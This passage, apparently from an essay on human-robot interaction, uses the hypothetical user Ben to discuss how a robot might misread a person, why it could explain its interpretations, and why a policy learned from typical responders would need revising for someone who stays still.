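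Ben may also misread the robot. Van der Meulen and colleagues point out that people and robots have even less in common than two people do, since their senses and needs differ. They advise designers to have the robot explain how it interprets the person. If the robot says, "I thought you hadn't seen me move the mug," Ben can correct that assumption as well as the conclusion the robot drew from it.

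Elmadagli and Renoux, like Jung, favour an interactional view of how people understand one another. But a robot built on that view could be biased in the same way. To tell whether Ben is responding to it, the robot needs expectations about how and how quickly people respond. If it learned these from people who glance and nod, it would treat his stillness as a breakdown and keep trying to repair a conversation that was going well. A policy frozen after training is as fixed as any model of beliefs. To suit Ben, the robot would have to revise the policy itself when he says, "I saw."
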